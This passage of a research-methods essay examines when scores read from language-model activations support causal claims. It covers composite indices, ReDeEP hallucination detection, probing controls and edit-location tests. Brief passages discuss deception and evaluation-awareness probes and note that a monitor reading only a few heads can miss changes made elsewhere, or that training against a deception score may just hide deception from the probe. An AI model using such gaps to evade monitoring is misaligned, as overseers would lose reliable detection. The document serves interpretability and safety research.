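Across prompts, the covariance of I and y is 0.2 and the variance of I is 1/3. The index therefore correlates with the behaviour at about 0.58, and a regression of y on I has a slope of 0.6. A researcher could easily report that raising the index by 1 raises the behaviour by 0.6. The actual effect depends on how the index rises:

| How the index rises by 1 | Change in y |
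|---|---|
| z₁ rises by 3 | 1.8 |
| z₂ or z₃ rises by 3 | 0 |
| all three rise by 1 | 0.6 |

The regression slope matches the last row because it averages over the mixtures of scores that occur naturally.

If each pair of scores has a correlation of 0.5, one hidden factor with equal loadings explains the correlations among the scores perfectly. The index then correlates with y at 0.82 instead of 0.58, and the slope is still 0.6. The index looks much more like a measure of a single cause, but the effects in the table are the same. The test of proportionality would detect the problem, because equal loadings require the scores to have equal covariances with y, and the covariances are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3.

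### Testing the components

The most direct check is to change each component separately and measure the behaviour. In the example, raising the index by 1 through a single score takes a change of three standard deviations, which could easily push the activation outside its natural range. Smaller steps avoid this and still distinguish the routes, since raising the index by 0.1 changes y by 0.18, 0 or 0.06 depending on the route.

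If probes overlap, changing only one score takes some care. Suppose two probes have weights (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Adding (1, 0) to the activation raises the first score by 1 and the second by 0.6. Adding (1, −0.75) instead raises the first by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. If two probes are nearly parallel, changing one score without the other requires a very large edit, so it makes more sense to treat them as one component.

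Another check exchanges one component for another, raising one and lowering the other so that the index stays fixed. Raising z₁ by 0.5 and lowering z₂ by 0.5 leaves I unchanged but raises y by 0.3. If the behaviour depended on the components only through the index, y would not change. Exchanging z₂ for z₃ has no effect here, so testing only that pair would make the index look like a cause. For a linear readout, the exchanges have to link all the components, for example z₁ with z₂ and z₂ with z₃.

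These checks can still miss interactions. A model might refuse only when two scores are high together, so raising either one alone does nothing. Effects can also cancel. When Tiwari and colleagues removed features that ranked high both for their truth probe and for the model's answer, the proportion of flipped answers rose until they had removed about 96 features. Removing more lowered it, because the lower-ranked features pushed the answer in the opposite direction. A small effect from removing a whole group is therefore weak evidence that its members have small effects.

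A researcher should also vary the weights. In the uncorrelated example, weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 raise the correlation between index and behaviour to 0.90, and weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 lower it to 0.33. A conclusion that holds for only one of these sets of weights mostly reflects the choice of weights.

Finally, researchers should set the weights before looking at the outcome. If they fit the weights to y, all the weight goes to z₁, and the "index" is just z₁ under a new name. With a different behaviour as the outcome, all the weight could go to z₂. *Formative Constructs as Tailored Aggregates* describes the same problem for socioeconomic status, where one researcher might fit the weights to life expectancy and another to happiness, and both would call the result socioeconomic status.

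Fitted weights also partly reflect chance. With 100 prompts, a regression of the outcome on 20 irrelevant scores explains about 20% of the variance on average. Choosing the components on one half of the data and testing them on the other avoids this problem. Tiwari and colleagues split their data this way. Removing the features that ranked high on both lists flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for features that only the probe weighted heavily and 1.0% for random features.

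### ReDeEP

In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model receives documents to base its answer on. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, built an index from the model's internal state to detect answers that the documents contradict or don't support. It has two kinds of component:

- The *context score* of an attention head starts from the 10% of document tokens that receive the most attention. It is the cosine similarity between the average last-layer activation of those tokens and that of the token being written.
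- The *stored-knowledge score* of an MLP block measures how much the block changes the model's provisional prediction of the next token. Sun and colleagues interpret this change as knowledge from training that the block adds.

The index for a token is

α × (sum of stored-knowledge scores) − β × (sum of context scores)

with the sums taken over selected blocks and heads. The heads are "copying heads", whose weights suggest that they copy information from one token to another. A high index is supposed to mean that the model relies too much on its training and too little on the documents.

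Sun and colleagues used validation data to choose the heads, blocks and weights separately for each model and dataset, so the same index name can refer to different composites. For Llama-2-13B, one version of the index used nine heads with β = 1.8 on the RAGTruth dataset, but eleven heads with β = 0.2 on Dolly.

They also tested each kind of component alone. The table gives ranking scores like those for the lookback detector, in per cent, where guessing would give 50. It covers the version of the index that works on passages instead of single tokens:

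| Model and dataset | Stored knowledge only | Context only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, RAGTruth | 61.8 | 71.0 | 74.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, Dolly | 63.8 | 75.5 | 79.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, RAGTruth | 60.8 | 69.2 | 72.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, Dolly | 73.3 | 61.7 | 73.5 |

Combining the context and stored-knowledge scores gives the best result in every row, which is a good reason to use both for detection. But in Llama-3-8B, the context scores carry most of the information on one dataset, while the stored-knowledge scores carry nearly all of it on the other. A high index therefore probably doesn't indicate the same fault on both datasets. In this version, a separate embedding model also computes the similarity between passages, so part of the index doesn't come from Llama's activations.

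These are tests of prediction. To test causation, Sun and colleagues replaced the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random noise, and multiplied the output of the five MLP blocks most related to unsupported answers by ten. As controls, they made the same changes to other heads in the same layers and to blocks in neighbouring layers. They then measured how much the changes lowered the probability the model assigned to a set of truthful answers. Changing the selected heads and blocks had significantly larger effects than changing the controls.

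This is evidence that those parts matter for producing truthful answers. It does not test the index, because the researchers did not set the index, or either kind of score, to a chosen value. Multiplying a block's output by ten also likely produces activations far from natural ones.

The context score can be low for at least two reasons. The head may attend to the wrong passage, or it may attend to the right one and the model may lose the information later. Sun and colleagues found that in 77.5% of the answers with errors, GPT-4o judged that the heads had attended to the right information. They conclude that the second reason is more common, whereas adding noise to the attention scores imitates the first.

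When the index for a token exceeds a threshold, the paper's error-correction method, AARF, multiplies the output of the copying heads by a constant above 1 and that of the selected MLP blocks by a constant below 1. GPT-4o rated the resulting answers somewhat more truthful than the unedited model's. The index causes the correction only by triggering it, and because AARF changes both kinds of component together, its success can't be attributed to either.

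Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found that much of the index's predictive success on RAGTruth came from the mixture of tasks. The dataset covers answering questions, summarizing, and writing text from structured data. Llama-2-7B made errors in 86% of its structured-data answers, compared with 52% for questions and 46% for summaries. A rule that flags every structured-data answer and nothing else scored 71.2%, close to the 73.2% they measured for the token version of ReDeEP. Within individual tasks, the index scored 63.6% on questions, 57.7% on summaries and 39.5% on structured data, the last of which is worse than guessing.

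Sun and colleagues argued that including both scores in one regression deals with the confounding between them, but the regression doesn't account for a common cause of both scores and the errors, such as the type of task. With Llama-3-8B, settings tuned on RAGTruth also transferred poorly to Dolly, scoring 50.1%, while settings tuned on Dolly scored 72.3% on RAGTruth.

### Other indices built from activations

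Averaging one probe's score over many tokens also creates an index. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) projects the activation at every token onto a direction for evaluation awareness and takes the mean as the score for the whole prompt. With ten tokens, a mean of 1 could come from ten scores of 1, or from one score of 10 and nine of 0. These two patterns could have very different effects on later layers. The researchers validated the score by how well it separated prompts in a dataset unlike the one they had used to find the direction. A score could pass this test even if the two patterns had different effects.

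*Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) goes further and changes the model's activations. A detector reads the model's state before it makes a decision, and a score above a threshold triggers steering towards honesty. To get the steering direction, the researchers compute a difference of means between honest and deceptive runs for each type of task, then average over the types. The intervention therefore changes activations along a composite direction, and the detector's score only decides which runs receive it. A fall in deception would support a claim about the direction. Testing a claim about the score would require changing the quantities that the detector reads. Steering along each task type's own direction would also help, because averaging cancels any components that point in opposite directions.

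Deception may not be a single property that one probe can measure. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared probes across 16 types of deception. The choice of system prompt used to build a probe explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, while the training data explained 2.5%. The paper recommends deciding which kinds of deceptive intent matter and building probes for those. VanderWeele similarly advises psychologists to define a construct before choosing items to measure it.

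Some indices can't be causes of a single answer because they have no value for a single answer. The *Alignment Quality Index (AQI)* (2025) measures how well a model's activations separate into clusters, such as those for safe and unsafe content. Changing it means changing the model or the set of prompts. Its two component indices are both ratios. The Xie–Beni index divides the spread within clusters by the squared distance between the closest cluster centres, and the Calinski–Harabasz index divides the spread between clusters by the spread within them. With two equally large clusters and n activations in total, the formulas give

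Xie–Beni × Calinski–Harabasz = (n − 2) / 4

so each index determines the other. Combining them then adds no information, and it is impossible to change one while holding the other fixed.

### Indices as predictors and outcomes

An index can be useful without being a cause. *Formative Constructs as Tailored Aggregates* proposes treating formative indices as summaries designed to predict one particular outcome. It compares them to an organism's adaptedness in biology, where each trait can be weighted by how well it predicts survival. The weights should then change with the outcome, and the index just needs a label that names the outcome. On this view, ReDeEP can use different settings for each dataset as a detector, if users test it on the kind of text they will apply it to.

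Predictive indices can combine more components than anyone could test one by one. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) computes 2L(1 + H) + 19 numbers for a model with L layers and H attention heads per layer, or 2,131 for a model with 32 of each. Two kinds of signal, how much each head attends to the source and how widely it spreads that attention, account for over 88% of the importance the detector assigns to its inputs. If the analysed text comes from a different model, the index cannot have caused that text, but it can still detect errors in it. *InterpDetect* (2025) likewise builds its detector on ReDeEP's two kinds of score.

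Indices are also easier to interpret as outcomes than as causes. VanderWeele considers it reasonable to average the items of a scale if the people using it value the items equally. Researchers can then measure a treatment's effect on the average, whether or not the average affects anything else. For example, *DECOR* (2026) scores each part of a model's response on four dimensions of manipulation, averages the four scores, and combines the parts into a "global deception index", weighting each part by its importance. The index is based on the text, so developers could use it to compare a model's answers before and after training.

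As with ratios, the components still matter when an index is the outcome. If training lowers one dimension of manipulation by 0.4 and raises another by 0.4, the average stays the same although the model's behaviour has changed.

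## Controls and what a causal claim should report

A control repeats an analysis with one ingredient removed. If the result stays the same, that ingredient probably did not produce it. Probe scores need several controls because an impressive result can come from the probe, the network's architecture, the size of an edit or the freedom to choose the edit, and controlling for one of these does not rule out the others.

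### Random labels and random networks

A probe can be accurate because the network represents the property or because the probe itself learned the labels. If each activation has 4,096 numbers, a linear probe can fit any yes-or-no labels on up to 4,097 activations, provided the activations are in general position. Testing on new prompts exposes most of this overfitting, but a probe can still memorise the labels of words that appear in both the training and test prompts.

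In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed *control tasks* to measure how much a probe can memorise. The researcher gives each word a random label, the same one in every sentence, and trains a second probe to predict these labels. The network is unlikely to represent labels invented after its training, so the second probe's accuracy measures memorisation. If the first probe is much more accurate, memorisation doesn't fully explain its accuracy.

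The property may also be readable from a network that has learned nothing. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotional content, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses "dead salmon" for any analysis that finds an explanation in a system known to contain no relevant mechanism.

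Its remedy is to run the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights. If m of B random copies score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

p = (1 + m) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies the smallest possible p-value is about 0.048, and with 100 it is about 0.01.

The paper reports three such tests, each with 100 random copies. In BERT, an early language model, probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better than the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, beat the random copies only in the middle layers.

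The third test used Pythia-160m, a small language model, and probes for the latitude and longitude of named places. The random copies kept the trained vectors for the input tokens and randomised only the layers after them. Probes on the token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates, and probes after the random layers still explained about 38%. Probes after the trained layers did clearly better than those after the random ones, so the trained layers had added something, though much of the geographic information was already in the token vectors.

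If a probe can also read a property from a random network, its success on a trained model isn't enough to show that a layer computes that property. The trained model may still use the property. For example, it could classify reviews by detecting the word "terrible", which a probe could also detect in a random network.

A trained network that lacks the proposed mechanism is often a more informative comparison. For example, Aswal and colleagues included a GPT-2 trained to write out its reasoning in words. It has no latent thoughts, but it showed some of the step-by-step pattern that earlier researchers had taken as evidence of reasoning in latent thoughts.

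### Random directions of equal size

If steering a model along a probe direction changes its behaviour, a push of the same size in any other direction might have had the same effect. Steering with random vectors of the same length tests this, but the test is easy to pass in a space with thousands of dimensions.

Directions of equal length can also produce edits of different sizes. Adding a vector of length 1 always moves the activation by 1, but erasing a direction removes the activation's component along that direction, which can be any size. If the activation is (3, 4), erasing the length-1 direction (1, 0) moves it by 3, erasing (0, 1) moves it by 4, and erasing (0.8, −0.6), also of length 1, doesn't move it at all. A researcher who erases directions should therefore measure how far each edit moved the activations.

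### A control fitted to scrambled labels

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) argues for a stricter control that keeps the whole procedure for finding a direction and removes only the information about the variable.

In its experiment, language models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a false hint that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. Across 2,116 questions, the hint raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points in the three main models. The models then explained their answers, and no model mentioned the hint in more than 6.4% of its explanations. The computation that produced an explanation might still have used the hint even when the explanation didn't mention it.

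The paper defines *causal access* to test this. An explanation has causal access to the hint at a given place in the network if replacing the hint's representation there with a different hint's moves the explanation towards what the different hint would produce. This shift must also be larger than the shift from a matched edit that carries no information about which option the hint named.

The method finds the direction for a swap by comparing activations on pairs of prompts that differ only in which option the hint names. From the differences, it estimates one vector for each option letter. The direction for a swap from B to D is D's vector minus B's, scaled to length 1. The matched edit uses the same procedure, but with the option letters in the training data scrambled. A second control uses a random direction drawn from a distribution with the same variances and covariances as the activations.

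The test uses two edits at the last token of the question prompt. One erases the component along the direction, and the other replaces it with its value under the other hint. The effect is the change in the model's next-token probabilities just before it writes the explanation, scaled so that changing the hint in the prompt has an effect of 1. To pass, the hint direction must have an effect clearly different from zero, and the control must reproduce less than half of it, even at the upper end of the 95% interval. The control's own effect must also be close to zero.

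| Model | Variance in the hint's representation predicted (R²) | Effect of the edit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.938 | 0.0000 (erasing) | fails: no clear effect |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.972 | 0.0001 (replacing) | fails: negligible effect |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.955 | 0.0028 (erasing) | fails: scrambled labels reproduce 61–76% of it |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.941 | 0.0005 (replacing) | passes, with unequal edits |

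The result for Llama-3.2-3B is the best argument for the scrambled control. The hint direction beat the random direction in all three repetitions, so researchers using only the random control would have accepted it. But the scrambled direction, with edits of about the same size, produced most of the same effect. The remaining quarter to two-fifths of the effect could be specific to the hint, so failing the test is not evidence that the explanation does not depend on the hint.

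Llama-3.2-1B passed, but its edits along the hint direction were about three times as large as those along the scrambled direction and about twelve times as large as those along the random one, so their larger effect may just come from their size. Changing the hint also changed whether it agreed with the answer the model was explaining, and the design can't separate the effect of the hint from the effect of that agreement.

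The largest of these effects is only 0.28% of the effect of changing the hint itself. This is unsurprising, because the hint stays in the prompt and the edit changes one direction at one token, so later layers can still get the hint from other tokens. The experiment therefore demonstrates the controls better than it tests whether models use hints in their explanations.

The same kind of control works for copied activations. Copying activations from the answering run into the explaining run changed the explanation's next-token prediction by 0.194 when both runs had the same hint, and by 0.189 when the copied activations came from a run with a different hint. Nearly all the change must therefore come from inserting activations from another run, regardless of the hint.

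Holding back prompts for the final test also matters. Erasing the hint direction in Llama-3.2-1B had a clear effect of +0.0018 on the 298 questions used to settle the design, but on the 1,616 questions held back for the final test, the effect was −0.0006 and not clearly different from zero.

### Edits at random locations

Researchers often take a successful edit as evidence that a property is located in the part they edited. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tests this inference on Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads. The test uses 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions.

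They first repeated an established method, training a truthfulness probe on each head and selecting the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. They then shifted each selected head's activations by a multiple of the difference between its average activations for true and false answers. This made the model's answers more truthful while keeping them informative. The same method worked much worse on 16 random sets of 16 heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸).

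But the comparison favoured the selected heads, because the difference of averages is mostly noise in a head where the probe finds little. Wang and Veitch therefore optimised the added vectors and their strength for each set of heads, to make true answers more likely and false ones less likely. Optimised edits at the 16 selected heads worked about as well as fine-tuning that wasn't restricted to particular heads, but optimised edits at random sets of heads were often just as good. Edits at five of 24 randomly chosen single heads were also as effective, although none of those five heads had an accurate probe.

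An effective edit at a location is therefore very weak evidence that the property is there. The experiment doesn't show that the selected heads are unimportant in ordinary use, since a trained edit may work through a route the model doesn't normally use. The selected heads also kept a slight advantage when the model rated answers supplied to it. For a fair comparison, researchers should optimise edits at rival locations as thoroughly as edits at the favoured one.

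### Several edits with the same score change

The controls so far can show that a particular edit has an unusual effect, but not that the *score* has an effect, because another edit with the same score change might behave differently. In the toy network where the score is h₁ + h₂ and the output is 3h₁ − h₂, adding (2, 0) raises the output by 6 and adding (0, 2) lowers it by 2. Both edits have length 2 and raise the score by 2, so the size of the edit can't explain the difference. Researchers who try several edits can avoid concluding that a score has a determinate effect just because one vector works. They should report the score change and length of every edit, because differences in length could otherwise be mistaken for ambiguity in the score.

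### Saying which explanations remain

Each control eliminates a particular rival explanation. Joshi and colleagues ask authors to state what their evidence leaves open, using three terms from causal inference:

- The *estimand* is the exact quantity that would answer the question, such as the average change in the probability of refusal when a score rises by 1.
- The *intervention class* is the set of edits the claim covers, such as adding multiples of one vector at one layer.
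- The *equivalence class* is the set of explanations that the evidence cannot tell apart.

The evidence *identifies* an estimand if all the explanations in the equivalence class give it the same value. In Wang and Veitch's experiment, the evidence identifies the effect of each edit but not the location of truthfulness.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which two components, A and B, each copy an input that is either 0 or 1, and the network outputs 1 if either component is 1. Suppose a researcher tests an explanation by setting every component it leaves out to zero. "Only A matters", "only B matters" and "both matter" then all predict the output perfectly. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't settle which one is right, because A and B are interchangeable.

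Further interventions can distinguish between explanations that fit the earlier results equally well. If the input is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1. If only B mattered, it would output 0. Setting B to 1 rules out "only A matters" in the same way, which leaves one explanation. But in a large network, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will separate the rival explanations.

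Sometimes the data make the separation impossible. Joshi and colleagues describe a method that learns concepts from pairs of texts. If sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, the method can recover only their combination. A probe trained on the same texts would have the same problem, so its author should say that the score may measure sentiment, topic or both.

### An audit of published papers

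Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims. An experiment that copies activations, for example, assumes that the copy doesn't activate a silent pathway.

One review covered ten selected papers on several kinds of method, including sparse autoencoders, probing and causal abstraction. One person classified each paper on four points: the kind of claim in the abstract, whether the text stated its assumptions, whether it included attempts to refute them, and whether it treated a performance measure as if it established the causal claim. None had a section devoted to its assumptions, though six discussed some of them. None fully tested an assumption, and three did so in part. Five used a performance measure in place of stated assumptions, and three more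 partly did.

In a second audit, two readers independently classified 30 papers using only their titles, abstracts and publication details. Neither found a section on assumptions, but this count adds almost nothing because an abstract cannot show whether the main text has one. The audit counted 19 of the 30 papers as substituting a performance measure for assumptions under a strict rule for resolving disagreements, and 26 under a lenient rule. The two readers' agreement on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions was only 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a later check, a new reader's agreement with the earlier classification was 0.08.

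The audit is therefore good evidence that ten prominent papers left assumptions unstated, but Lin and Liu acknowledge that a sample of ten can't measure how common this is. Requiring a separate section is also a strict standard, since an author can state an assumption clearly next to the experiment that depends on it.

Lin and Liu's proposal doesn't depend on the counts. They ask authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and what strategy supports it, number the assumptions in the text, and give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a possible refutation for each core assumption. They also ask authors to explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. Lin and Liu concede that this could become a formality. A useful entry for a steering experiment would be "we assume that the vector does not activate pathways that are inactive on natural prompts", followed by the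 result of testing that assumption.

### Can a formal method validate the variables?

None of these requirements determines which variables to study, and arguably no formal method can. Causal inference starts after someone has defined the variables, and any choice of variables excludes hypotheses that need different ones. A causal graph with a node called "truthfulness" can't establish that the node represents truthfulness, so a person has to judge that by looking at examples.

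The statistician David Freedman argued in 1991 that no statistical technique could replace the kind of work John Snow did when he investigated cholera in London in 1854. Snow went from house to house to find out which company supplied the water. The equivalent for language models would be to define each variable in ordinary language, have a language model judge whether texts fit the definition, check samples by hand, and publish the whole procedure so that others could dispute it.

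This is right about labels. Noël's evaluation-awareness directions depended heavily on how the prompts were framed, and no theorem could determine which framing was correct. Publishing the examples would at least let readers see what a score had been trained to detect. The checks also need a large enough sample. If 100 hand-checked examples contain no errors, the true error rate could still be about 3%.

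But researchers can reject a variable by experiment without judging its meaning. The choice of outcome and permitted changes depends partly on their purpose. Once they have specified these and the formula, it is a matter of fact whether different ways of setting the score have the same effect. Different ways of setting total cholesterol have different effects on heart disease, and this would be true even if everyone agreed on what "total cholesterol" meant.

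Human labelling also can't establish that a score is a cause. In *What Would Falsify It?*, the labels were exact because the experiment set which option each hint named. The hint's representation was highly predictable, but even with exact labels, the evidence for causal access failed in three of the four models.

A deterministic network can have a well-formed structural causal model, contrary to a more technical version of the objection, which holds that such models need random noise from outside. Any randomness in a structural causal model comes from its outside variables. For a network, the outside variable is the prompt, as in Asiaee's equations, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the distribution of prompts as its probability distribution. The model doesn't need separate noise at every layer.

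The main difficulty is that nobody can set a score independently of its components, and adding noise to the network's layers would not change that.

### When a useful proxy is enough

A pragmatic researcher may reply that a score can be useful without being a cause, since a detector for sleeper agents, for example, only has to detect them. Joshi and colleagues accept that interpretability has had practical successes of this kind, such as helping chess grandmasters improve by teaching them concepts extracted from a network. Lin and Liu's rules apply only to papers that make causal claims, so an engineer can avoid them by describing what a tool does without causal language.

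This reply works when people use the score on the kind of data they tested it on and don't try to change the score. Even then, the test needs a suitable baseline, such as the rule that used only the type of task and nearly matched ReDeEP.

The reply fails if a change in the data breaks the correlation. Within one of the three task types, ReDeEP did worse than guessing. Testing on new data can reveal such failures, but only if users know which conditions to test. A well-supported causal account can help users predict which changes matter, although it too may hold only for the original model and prompts.

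If a developer trains a model to lower its deception score and expects this to reduce deception, that expectation is a causal claim, even if the developer calls the score a proxy. The training could reduce deception, or it could change how the model represents deception so that the old probe no longer detects it.

Wang and Veitch could change a model's truthfulness through many different heads, so a monitor that reads only a few heads may miss a change made through others. The monitor's past accuracy would not reveal this risk, because it was measured on a model without the change.

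### One finding at three strengths

Suppose a refusal probe at layer 14 of a chat model ranks refused prompts above answered ones 95% of the time, and adding a vector that raises the probe's score by 2 increases the refusal rate from 20% to 60%. An author could report this finding in three ways.

"On new prompts from these sources, the layer-14 refusal score ranks a refused prompt above an answered one 95% of the time" is a claim about prediction. Supporting it requires new prompts, a measure of uncertainty, and a comparison with simple predictors such as topic and format. If the author also claims that training made refusal readable at this layer, a comparison with random networks is necessary too, but neither claim requires editing the activations.

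"Adding this vector at every token of layer 14 raises refusals from 20% to 60% on these prompts" is a causal claim about the vector. To support it, the author needs to make the edit and test it on prompts not used to choose the vector or its strength. To claim that the effect is specific to refusal, the author also needs to test random vectors and vectors fitted to scrambled labels, using edits of the same measured size. The author should report whether the model still answers sensibly, since nonsense might be mistaken for refusal.

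"Raising the layer-14 refusal score by 2 raises refusals by about 40 percentage points, whichever of the listed edits produces the rise" is a causal claim about the score. Testing it requires several edits that raise the score equally but change the rest of the activation in different ways, including ways in which natural activations vary. The author should report each edit's effect, its length, how far it takes the activations from their natural range, and which explanations remain. If the edits raise refusals by between 36 and 44 points, the wording is reasonable for those edits and prompts. If the increases range from 5 to 70 points, the author should return to the second wording and name the vector.
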